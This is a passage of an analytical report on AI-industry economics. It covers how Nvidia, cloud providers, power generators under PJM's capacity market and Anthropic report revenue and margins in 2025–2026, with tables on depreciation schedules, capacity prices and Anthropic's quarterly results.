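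### What else moves these revenues

Export controls reduced Nvidia's revenue without slowing any American developer. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders, which cut its gross margin for that quarter from about 71% to about 61%. By the October quarter H20 sales were only about $50 million, in a market that Nvidia's chief executive valued at $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Part of the dip in mid-2025 therefore reflects trade policy. Trade policy was still distorting the figures in November 2026, when Nvidia was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

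New products also affect margins and average revenue per chip. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026 because it was shipping more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process, which is less profitable at first, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, brought in only about $2 billion in the October 2025 quarter, or 5% of the company's computing revenue. With the mix of chips changing this quickly, average revenue per chip could rise sharply even if Nvidia didn't raise the price of any model.

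During a shortage, suppliers' sales stop tracking what developers want. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK Hynix's customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply, and that its capacity is effectively sold out until 2029. If demand suddenly doubled, SK Hynix could not ship any more for some time. Its revenue could rise only through higher prices, which its long-term contracts keep within an agreed range. Over the next few years, its sales volumes will mostly reflect how fast it can expand its factories.

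Some customers have also responded to shortages by ordering HBM in stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, so that they can build more accelerators from the same amount of memory. A count of HBM stacks would then show growth even if the total amount of memory stayed the same.

Many of Nvidia's buyers have no frontier model. In its October 2025 results, Nvidia listed a US Department of Energy supercomputer with 100,000 of its chips and plans for more than 250,000 in South Korea. Such sales are weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic is developing its next model. Separating hyperscalers from other customers doesn't exclude these sales, because both groups buy chips for many purposes besides frontier AI.

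Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, by contrast, support frontier development without adding to Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia announced in November 2025 that Anthropic would run on its systems for the first time. Before then, even a sudden jump in Anthropic's use of computing might not have shown up in Nvidia's accounts.

Some of the missing activity appears at Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, but its revenue also understates growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose 65% between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. If Google paid the same price per TPU in both quarters, Broadcom's TPU revenue would also have risen 65%. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, so revenue per unit of computing power would have fallen by about 18% in three months. Broadcom also sells networking chips and software, so its total revenue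 is an even weaker guide to growth in computing power.

Exchange rates and the length of a quarter can also distort growth rates. TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 50.9% in Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Nvidia's quarter ending in January 2027 will include an extra week, which would raise its revenue by about 8% even if weekly sales did not change.

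## Measuring what cloud providers earn

Cloud providers buy most of these chips and have to earn the money back by renting out computing capacity. The table covers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and two smaller providers, Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle is a database company that now builds data centres for OpenAI, and CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. The figures are for July to September 2026, except Oracle's, which are for June to August.

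| Provider | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Operating margin | Capital expenditure, whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0bn | 39% | 39% | $75.9bn |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | 48% | Not published (whole company: 50%) | $45.2bn |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% | 36% | $51.4bn |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | $7.4bn | 121% | Not published (whole company: 35%) | $28.5bn |
| CoreWeave | $3.7bn | 168% | At least 10%, adjusted | $37–39bn planned for all of 2026 |

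CoreWeave grew fastest but made a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). AWS grew slowest, and Amazon (2026) reported that its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion.

Only AWS and Google Cloud publish a separate margin for a large cloud business. Microsoft gave Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026), but it now reports Azure in the same division as its Microsoft 365 office software. Oracle's operating profit of $6.73 billion (智通财经, *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报*, 2026) includes its older software business.

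Capital expenditure figures also combine cloud spending with other spending. Most of Amazon's capital expenditure goes to AWS and AI (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*), but some pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet's record $51.4 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*) also buys computing for Google Search and Google DeepMind.

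### How much of the revenue comes from AI

Cloud providers also host websites, company databases and other ordinary software. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI brought in 10% of AWS's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 27% of Azure's and 36% of Google Cloud's. If AI revenue doubled and nothing else changed, AWS's total revenue would grow only 10%, while Google Cloud's would grow 36%.

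Growth has sped up at both companies. AWS grew 28% in the first quarter (Amazon, 2026), 37% in the second and 39% in the third. Google Cloud grew 63% in the first quarter (S&P Global, 2026) and 103% in the third.

Much of the acceleration at AWS probably came from Bedrock, a service that sells access to Claude and other models. In May, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues predicted that Bedrock would add nine percentage points to AWS's growth in the second quarter, and growth rose by nine points. Other parts of AWS may have contributed, but a prediction made before the results is better evidence than an explanation made afterward.

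Even so, revenue understates how quickly use is growing. In the third quarter, Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while AWS's total revenue was 1.4 times as high.

Oracle's revenue is more directly linked to frontier training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*. In the quarter to August, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity to customers, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. Oracle earns rent on new capacity for only part of the quarter in which it opens, so the full effect on revenue will come later.

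### Why margins differ so much

Most of CoreWeave's loss comes from its debt. Its net interest bill was $846 million, or 23% of revenue. The chief executive said that CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, had reached double digits (24/7 Wall St., *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule*, 2026). At 10%, adjusted operating profit would be $366 million, less than half the interest bill. CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now, and one analyst calls the company "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026).

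Part of the problem is that CoreWeave borrows before its new sites earn anything. It plans to spend almost three times its 2026 revenue on new capacity this year. Oracle has also borrowed heavily, and CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026) puts its debt at $125 billion. Oracle's capital expenditure of $28.5 billion exceeded its total quarterly revenue.

Interest comes out after operating profit, so it can't explain why CoreWeave's operating margin is also low. The gap with Amazon and Google is partly due to the chips those companies design themselves, which save them Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% on each chip they would otherwise have bought. By November 2025, Amazon's Trainium chips were handling more than half of Bedrock's tokens. Smaller cloud companies depend on Nvidia and also pay it more for networking equipment. Nishball and colleagues compared two similar clusters and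 found that the smaller company paid 94% more for networking, which raised the cost of the whole cluster by 10%.

A cloud provider's earnings also depend on its contract terms. CoreWeave and Oracle mostly rent out chips for several years at a fixed price, while AWS's Bedrock charges by use. When an AWS customer buys Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue, and AWS gets a fee for the computing plus a share of the sale. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock had an operating margin of about 55% in the first quarter of 2026. Bedrock brought in 4% of AWS's revenue but accounted for 30% of the year's increase in gross profit.

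AWS takes more risk in return, because nobody guarantees that customers will keep buying tokens. Bedrock's revenue is also a better guide to current AI use than rental revenue, because a developer with a five-year rental contract pays the same whether or not it uses the chips.

Oracle has begun to sign contracts in which customers pay in advance or bring their own chips. A customer that brings its own chips presumably pays Oracle only for the building, power and upkeep. If such deals become common, Oracle's revenue will grow more slowly than the computing in its data centres.

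The mix of customers and the way companies allocate costs also affect margins. Google Cloud collects the revenue when outside companies pay to use Gemini, Google's family of models, but Alphabet records the cost of developing Gemini separately. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Cloud made $6.6 billion of operating profit on $20 billion of revenue, a margin of 33%. Alphabet's central costs, mostly shared AI research, were $5.4 billion. Charging all of them to Google Cloud would cut its margin to 6%, but Google also uses Gemini in search and its other products, so the true margin lies between 6% and 33%.

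### Are the largest providers earning rents?

Amazon publishes enough for a rough test. Over the twelve months to September 2026, its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash, $42.4 billion less than it spent on property and equipment. That spending was therefore $210.7 billion, up from $115.9 billion in the previous twelve months. AWS's quarterly operating profit rose by $6.4 billion, equivalent to $25.6 billion a year.

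The extra profit equals 12% of the latest year's spending or 22% of the previous year's. Both are above the 10% that Rackco's owners could have earned elsewhere, which suggests that AWS earns some rent. The true return may be higher, because some of the equipment is for Amazon's shops and warehouses and some was not yet earning anything. However, the return on AI would be lower if some of the extra profit came from older equipment or ordinary computing.

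These profits also depend on how long AWS expects its chips to last.

### Writing off $10 billion of chips

Suppose a provider buys $10 billion of chips and rents them out for $4 billion a year. Electricity, staff and other running costs come to $1 billion a year, which leaves $3 billion before depreciation. The chips work for six years, but the provider can choose how quickly to write them off.

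| Write-off period | Depreciation a year | Operating profit a year until written off | Operating profit a year after that | Total over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $3.33bn | −$0.33bn | $3bn | $8bn |
| Five years | $2.00bn | $1.00bn | $3bn | $8bn |
| Six years | $1.67bn | $1.33bn | – | $8bn |

The provider reports a loss on the first schedule and a healthy profit on the third, although its customers, chips and cash are the same. The total is $8 billion in every case, because the choice of schedule only moves profit from one year to another. But AI companies bought most of their chips recently, so they are still in the years when that choice affects reported profit most.

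Total profit does change if the chips stop earning sooner than expected. If nobody rents them after four years, they will have brought in $12 billion before depreciation, for a total profit of $2 billion. A provider using the six-year schedule would have reported $5.3 billion of profit by then and would have to write off the chips' remaining $3.3 billion of book value.

A provider's economic rent depends on how long its chips actually last, not on the lifespan used in its accounts. Recovering a $10 billion investment with a 10% return takes about $2.3 billion a year over six years, or $4.0 billion a year over three. If the provider takes in $3 billion a year, it earns $0.7 billion a year in rent if the chips last six years, but falls $1 billion a year short if they last three.

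Microsoft's finance chief said that about three-quarters of the $45.2 billion the company spent in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). A year of purchases at that rate would come to about $136 billion. Writing them off over three years instead of six would add $22.6 billion to Microsoft's annual expenses, equal to 12% of its current operating profit.

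### The dispute over useful lives

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by writing off chips too slowly. He argued that Nvidia brings out better chips every two or three years, so older ones lose their value long before the companies finish writing them off. Amazon had already moved partway towards this view at the start of 2025, when it cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that five years is the shortest period any of the large providers uses, so AWS's high margin doesn't come from writing off equipment more slowly than its rivals.

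Oracle has offered the best evidence against Burry. It said that every GPU contract that expired in its June–August 2026 quarter led to a renewal or a new rental at 20% above the original price. Most of the chips were at least four years old, which means they predated the H100 and were at least two generations behind Nvidia's latest products. Oracle also said that customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs.

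That is strong evidence that a three-year life was too short for those chips, but weaker evidence about the chips providers are buying now. Oracle owned far fewer chips four years ago than it does today, and the old ones came up for renewal during a severe shortage.

### What old chips rent for

Rental prices test chips' useful lives more directly than accounts do, because they show what someone will pay for an old chip today. The price of one-year H100 contracts hit a low in October 2025. Nishball and colleagues found that it had risen 40% by the start of May 2026.

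The evidence since then is less direct but suggests the market is still tight. Oracle's renewals cover the summer, but the 20% increase is measured against contracts signed years earlier, so it can't be used to extend the H100 index. In late October, Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, and Amazon's chief executive said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. None of this evidence includes a price for the autumn, and prices could have levelled off while remaining high.

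A price rise of this size can more than double a provider's profit. If the provider in the example wrote off its chips over five years and could raise its prices by 40%, its revenue would go from $4 billion to $5.6 billion and its operating profit from $1 billion to $2.6 billion, even though its chips would do no more computing than before. Most providers would gain more slowly, because they can raise prices only as contracts expire.

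Better software is one reason old chips have held their value. Nishball and colleagues show that three software improvements together raised the output of one recent Nvidia chip about 14-fold when running a particular AI model. Older chips can also gain from new software, though not necessarily as much.

Scarcity is probably the bigger reason. Nvidia's GB300 produces tokens about 90% more cheaply than the H100. If developers could rent as many GB300s as they wanted at cost, nobody doing this kind of work would pay more for an H100 than a tenth of what it costs to own and run. The H100's price can rise only because there aren't enough newer chips. Assuming a six-year life therefore partly means assuming that the shortage will last.

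### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. When the value of such a stake changes, the owner's net profit changes too, even if its cloud business hasn't changed.

Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, but its net profit fell 24%. The company lost $8.66 billion on shares in other companies, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon's operating profit rose 61%, but its net profit fell slightly, mainly because the 2025 figure included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Microsoft's net profit rose 32%, but only 18% without its investments in OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

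Operating profit avoids this problem, but it still includes revenue that the supplier helped to pay for. A deal that Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced in November 2025 shows how such revenue arises. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, running on Nvidia's chips. If both investors pay in full, the accounts work like this:

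1. Anthropic receives $15 billion and gives the investors shares. Nobody records any revenue.
2. Microsoft buys Nvidia systems to supply the computing. Nvidia records the sale as revenue on delivery, and Microsoft records capital expenditure.
3. Anthropic pays for the computing as Microsoft provides it, which adds $30 billion to Azure's revenue over the life of the contract.
4. Microsoft charges the cost of the systems against its operating profit over several years. Any gain or loss on the Anthropic shares stays outside operating profit.

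Anthropic also receives money from customers, so nobody can tell whether the money it pays Microsoft came from them or from investors. At most, half of the $30 billion comes from the two suppliers, including a sixth from Microsoft's own $5 billion. If Anthropic would have bought the same computing with customers' money anyway, the investments added nothing to Azure's revenue.

The same method works for a single quarter. It subtracts the cash a supplier invested in a customer from the revenue it received from that customer. If Anthropic spent all $5 billion of Microsoft's investment at Azure within a year, that would average $1.25 billion a quarter, or less than 4% of Azure's revenue. Circular money can distort growth much more than revenue. If Anthropic spent a $5 billion tranche of Amazon's financing at AWS in a single quarter, removing it would lower AWS's revenue by 11% and reduce its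 annual growth from 39% to 24%.

Suppliers rarely publish what each customer pays them, so the developer's accounts are often more useful. If a developer's computing bill exceeds its revenue, investors or lenders must cover at least the difference. For Anthropic, that difference was about half the bill in early 2025 and zero a year later. Neither suppliers' figures nor this calculation includes indirect support, such as Broadcom's promise to absorb losses on loans for Anthropic's chips.

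### Google as its own supplier

Google's accounts have the opposite problem, because Google DeepMind's training adds nothing to Google Cloud's revenue. If Google moved chips from outside customers to DeepMind, its cloud revenue could fall while it developed frontier models faster.

Google Cloud's revenue can also jump for reasons unrelated to the computing it rents out. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that Google may have received one-off royalties when Broadcom sold TPUs to Anthropic. Royalties cost Google almost nothing to earn, so they would also raise its cloud margin.

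Alphabet's capital expenditure includes the chips that DeepMind uses, so it is a better guide to Google's own AI development than cloud revenue. But it also rises when equipment gets more expensive, and the timing of deliveries can move it from one quarter to another. In the third quarter, higher memory prices pushed up Microsoft's spending, while late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies kept the total below its plan.

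## Measuring what power suppliers earn

Only some power companies gain much when power is scarce, even though chips earn nothing without electricity. Electricity is one of the smaller costs of running a data centre, and regulation or long contracts fix much of what power companies earn.

### What it costs to run a watt of chips

One watt of computing equipment running all year uses 8.76 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 61 cents at $70 per megawatt-hour (7 cents a kilowatt-hour). Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's GB300 systems cost $37.40 per watt, or about $7.50 a year over five years. Electricity is then about 8% of the two costs combined.

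That share depends on the price of power and on how long the equipment lasts:

| Electricity price per MWh | Equipment lasts 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| $114.50 | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| $191 | 12% | 18% | 24% |

The two higher prices come from PJM, the largest American grid operator, which covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), wholesale power there cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, including transmission and other charges. It cost $191 in January, the most expensive month in the year to June. Even if power always cost $191 and the equipment lasted seven years, electricity would be less than a quarter of the total. Adding the cost of the building and a return on the money invested would lower every figure in the table.

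Rental prices lead to a similar answer. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud company has to charge at least $4.92 an hour for a Vera Rubin chip to earn its usual return on a five-year contract. The chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, so its electricity costs up to 16 cents an hour at $70 per megawatt-hour, or 3% of the rent, and up to 26 cents at $114.50. If the higher figure were doubled to allow for cooling and the rest of the server, electricity would still be only about a tenth of the rent.

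Waiting for power costs much more than the power itself. Suppose a company buys a gigawatt of GB300 systems for $37.4 billion and then waits a year for a grid connection. If the chips are useful for five years from delivery, the company loses a fifth of what it paid for them, or about $7.5 billion, while a year's electricity would have cost $0.6 billion.

Suppose the company could generate its own power from gas immediately, at $150 per megawatt-hour instead of $70. It would pay an extra $3.5 billion over five years, so the generators would be worth having if they avoided a delay of more than about six months. A company that expected the delay could lose less by buying the chips later, but it would go without the income the chips would have earned in the meantime.

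### Four kinds of seller

| Seller | Where the money comes from | What a power shortage does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated utilities, such as Exelon | An approved return on the wires and plants they build | Gives them more to build, at about the same rate of return |
| Merchant generators, such as Constellation, Vistra, Talen and NRG | Market prices or long contracts | Raises earnings on output they have not yet sold |
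| Equipment makers, such as GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Bloom Energy | Selling and servicing turbines or fuel cells | Raises prices on new orders |
| Plants paid through a grid operator's capacity market, such as PJM's | Payments for being available when demand peaks | Raises the payments, up to any price cap |

A regulated utility owns the local wires and, in some states, power plants. A state commission sets the utility's prices so that it can recover its costs and earn an approved return on what it has built. If a utility spends $1 billion on new lines, half of it shareholders' money, and the commission allows a 10% return on that half, shareholders earn $50 million in the first year. They earn the same whether wholesale power costs $50 or $500 per megawatt-hour. If the approved return is close to what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, the utility earns little economic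 rent.

Exelon, which delivers electricity in cities including Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, had revenue of $7.32 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026). It considers about 11 gigawatts of new data-centre demand highly probable and has a $41.7 billion investment plan, but it expects earnings to grow only 5% to 7% a year, probably near the top of that range. Exelon is also not guaranteed to earn the return that regulators approve. Its adjusted earnings were $0.87 a share, but its unadjusted earnings were $0.70 after write-downs, other charges and costs that regulators refused to let it recover.

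A utility's revenue can also mislead. Many utilities buy electricity for their customers and pass on the cost without a markup, so their revenue rises with wholesale prices even when their profit doesn't.

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy make gas turbines, and Bloom Energy makes fuel cells that turn gas into electricity at the customer's site. All three earn money when customers build generating capacity, and then from servicing it. On-site equipment appeals to data centres because it can avoid the wait for a grid connection. At a hypothetical $3 per watt, it would add only 8% to the cost of a GB300 system, so buyers in a hurry can afford to pay more for it.

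Higher prices take time to reach a turbine maker's revenue. If a manufacturer with four years of orders raises its prices by 30% today, it will still deliver next year's turbines at the old prices. A power shortage would therefore affect its orders years before its revenue. Shareholders can gain sooner, and GE Vernova's shares were among the best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024.

### Capacity prices in PJM

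PJM runs auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available when demand peaks. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers. Every plant it accepts normally receives the same price per megawatt per day, on top of what it earns from selling electricity. Customers who agree to cut their use at peak times can also take part. PJM passes the money on without taking a profit.

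The table uses prices from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Delivery years run from June to May. The last column is based on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | PJM's estimate without the cap | Total | Share due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | – | $3.9bn | – |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | – | $2.2bn | – |
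| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2bn | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7bn | 54%, combined with 2026/27 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | $16.1bn | 54%, combined with 2025/26 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | $16.4bn | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | $16.4bn | 38% |

Prices in the four years before 2022/23 ranged from $77 to $165, so the increase looks smaller against a longer record, though it is still large. PJM estimates that the 2028/29 auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap.

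The monitor's estimates compare actual charges with what they would have been if PJM had left data centres out of its forecast. Over the last four auctions, the difference is $29.4 billion. Data centres will not pay all of that, because all customers pay the higher price for capacity. Data centres make up about 13% of the peak demand PJM forecasts for 2028/29. If they paid 13% of that year's charges, they would pay about $2.1 billion, but the monitor estimates that their demand added $6.3 billion to plant owners' income. As with memory chips, part of what suppliers gain from AI comes from customers who have nothing to do with AI.

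*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts most of the blame on PJM instead. It argues that PJM's auction design is poor and that errors in its grid model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The price history gives this argument some support, because in 2025/26, when the price rose more than ninefold, PJM also changed how it rates plants, which reduced the capacity they could sell. The two explanations are compatible, since extra demand raises prices more when the rules make supply look scarcer. The monitor's figures show what data centres added under the existing rules, and a different auction design could have made them smaller.

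Much of the demand behind these prices did not exist when PJM set them. In the auction for 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, including about $6.2 billion to ones that had not yet been built, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Plant owners will receive the auction price even if some of those data centres never open.

### What merchant generators gained

A plant that PJM rates at 1,000 megawatts earned $10.6 million in capacity payments in 2024/25 and will earn $118.6 million in 2028/29. If the plant would have stayed open at the old price and its costs don't change, the extra $108 million is economic rent. Without the price cap, the 2028/29 payment would have been about $202 million.

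NRG's results show how hard this gain is to find in a company's accounts. Its revenue rose 24% to $9.47 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit rose from $152 million to $561 million. EconoTimes credits higher capacity prices in the East and better margins in Texas.

PJM's capacity price was $59 per megawatt-day higher than in the same quarter of 2025. For that increase alone to add $409 million to quarterly profit, NRG would have needed about 75,000 megawatts of capacity in PJM, more than half of all the capacity PJM bought. Most of the gain must have come from other sources, such as Texas or a larger fleet of plants.

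Constellation owns many nuclear plants in PJM. In the second quarter of 2026, the average capacity price was 2.7 times as high as a year earlier, yet Constellation's net profit fell to $513 million, according to *Constellation Energy Corporation Bottom Line Retreats In Q2* (2026). BFM Bourse's *Constellation Energy rassure sur les datacenters et relève ses prévisions* reported that the company then beat expectations in the third quarter and raised its targets for the year. A generator's net profit can change with plant outages and the value of its contracts for future sales. For nuclear owners, it also depends on the investments they hold to pay for dismantling their plants.

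Generators in PJM make most of their money from selling energy rather than capacity, and energy prices have risen too. The average energy charge was $72.68 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up 48% on a year earlier. But most of that increase came from January, when the charge averaged $155, probably because of winter weather rather than AI. From February to June the average was about $52, only slightly above the $49 for the whole first half of 2025.

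How much a generator gains from such a month depends on its contracts and its fuel. A nuclear plant that sold its output years ago at $50 still receives $50 when the market price reaches $155. A gas plant without a contract gets the higher price, but if expensive gas raised the price, it spends most of the extra revenue on fuel. A nuclear plant with unsold output gains the most, because its fuel costs stay about the same.

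Long contracts can also favour a generator by locking in a high price before new supply arrives. However, a data centre that buys power from an existing plant adds demand without adding supply. Constellation has begun to offer contracts that combine its existing plants with new batteries, new generation and customers who agree to reduce their use (Martucci, 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). The company will have to pay for the new capacity, so it may keep less of the price as rent than if it sold only an existing plant's output.

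### Why high prices have brought so little new supply

New plants would normally compete away the rents of existing ones, but in the July 2026 auction PJM bought only 525 megawatts from new or upgraded plants, 0.4% of the total. It fell about 6,800 megawatts short of its target, after a shortfall of about 6,500 in the previous auction.

New power supply faces obstacles beyond grid approval. PJM (2025) reported in July that developers had yet to build more than 46,000 megawatts of plants it had already approved. Many developers were struggling with permits, supply chains or changing costs. Late transmission upgrades also reduced how much power PJM could count on moving into some areas in 2028/29.

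Uncertainty about AI discourages investors from building power plants. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey government study, concludes that uncertain data-centre demand and possible changes to the market have made new plants unattractive. PJM's auction also sets the price for only one year at a time, while a power plant takes decades to pay for itself. The owner of an old plant can collect $325 a day per megawatt for the year, but a company deciding whether to build has to guess what the price will be in 2035.

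Utilities' demand forecasts can change quickly. PJM plans a one-time purchase of new capacity, starting in March 2027, to fill the 2028/29 shortfall. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that the purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers. A developer hoping to sell that capacity to PJM might find less than a tenth of the expected demand.

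PJM wants to charge the large customers that need this capacity for it (PJM, 2026). It is also changing the financial guarantees it requires from the companies that buy electricity for them. These terms affect suppliers' returns, because a utility that has committed to pay for capacity could lose money if a planned data centre never opens.

The market monitor wants to go further and remove data centres from the main auction. Utility Dive reports that under this proposal, data centres would arrange their own generation or buy capacity in separate auctions with 15-year contracts. Builders of new plants would get the long commitment they now lack, while existing plants would lose some of their extra income, which the monitor estimates at $6.3 billion for 2028/29.

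The dispute now extends to the next main auction, which PJM plans to hold in December 2026. The monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to postpone it until data centres are removed from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*). If they succeed, plant owners could earn less even if developers keep building data centres at the same pace.

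Faster grid connections would also eventually reduce scarcity. In November 2026, PJM proposed studying large new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). But a project can still have to wait for transmission lines and turbines after it has permission to connect.

### Years behind, and mixed with everyone else's demand

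PJM set the capacity price for 2028/29 in July 2026. Generators will be paid that price between June 2028 and May 2029, two to three years after the auction. PJM normally holds auctions more than three years ahead, so the gap will lengthen when it returns to that schedule. A generator's capacity payments for autumn 2026 therefore reflect a forecast made before July 2025, while Nvidia's sales for the same months come from systems it has just delivered.

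PJM also holds smaller auctions closer to the delivery year, in which companies can buy or sell capacity to adjust their positions. The last one for 2026/27, in February 2026, cleared at $164.70, half the main auction's price, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). This suggests the market looked less tight as the year approached, although a small auction can easily produce an unusual price. Generators still receive the $329.17 they locked in earlier, so the lower price doesn't reduce that revenue.

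Demand from other customers further dilutes the effect of AI. Electricity use in PJM was only 2.5% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the world's installed AI computing power grew 2.6-fold over roughly the same period. If AI accounted for half of the data-centre demand in PJM's 2028/29 forecast and AI's demand then doubled, total peak demand would rise by only about 6%. A hot summer or a few factory closures could easily hide a change of that size.

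Capacity payments to generators don't track even the growth of data centres very closely. Between the auctions for 2025/26 and 2028/29, the data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts grew 2.7-fold, from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts. Total capacity charges had risen more than sixfold in the year before this period, but during it they rose only 12%, from $14.7 billion to $16.4 billion, mostly because the cap held prices down.

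Better chips widen the gap between sales of computing and sales of electricity. A cloud provider that replaced its GB300 systems with Vera Rubin systems could double its computing capacity without buying more electricity. Nvidia would record billions of dollars in new sales, while the power company's revenue would stay the same.

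## Measuring what the AI developers earn

Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks to learn whether OpenAI or Anthropic made money. Anthropic then applied to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it added its third-quarter results to its prospectus. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the sale raised $81.3 billion. As a listed company, Anthropic will now have to publish accounts every quarter, as its largest suppliers do. OpenAI is still private, and Alphabet does not report Google DeepMind's results separately.

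### Anthropic's first three quarters of 2026

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | −$1,667m | −12% |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | +$974m | 19% |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | −$567m | 15% |

Rijo gives Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of the year as $693 million. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost $1,667 million in the first quarter. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives a nine-month loss of $1.26 billion, which agrees with this. The first quarter's compute cost and adjusted margin come from similar subtractions and are approximate. Nobody has audited any of the 2026 figures yet.

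The adjusted margin leaves out staff pay in shares, charitable donations that use no cash, and legal settlements, as 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, explains.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from just under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In that second quarter, Anthropic made the only operating profit of its last seven quarters. Revenue per dollar of compute then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when the compute bill grew 78% and revenue grew 47%.

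### What short-term compute cost

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. It says the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

Short-term deals made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much more it paid for them than it would have under long contracts, but a 13% premium would have been enough to cause the loss. Without that premium, the same compute would have cost about $570 million less, and Anthropic would have broken even. A premium of about 16% would account for the whole fall in the adjusted margin, from 19% to 15%.

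The true premium may have been much larger. If it matched the 40% rise in H100 rental prices up to May 2026, the extra cost was $1.4 billion. Anthropic's adjusted margin at long-term prices would then have been about 23%.

A developer may have little choice but to pay such prices. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes points out that when a contracted data centre is late, Anthropic has to limit customers' use, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its dedicated infrastructure opens.

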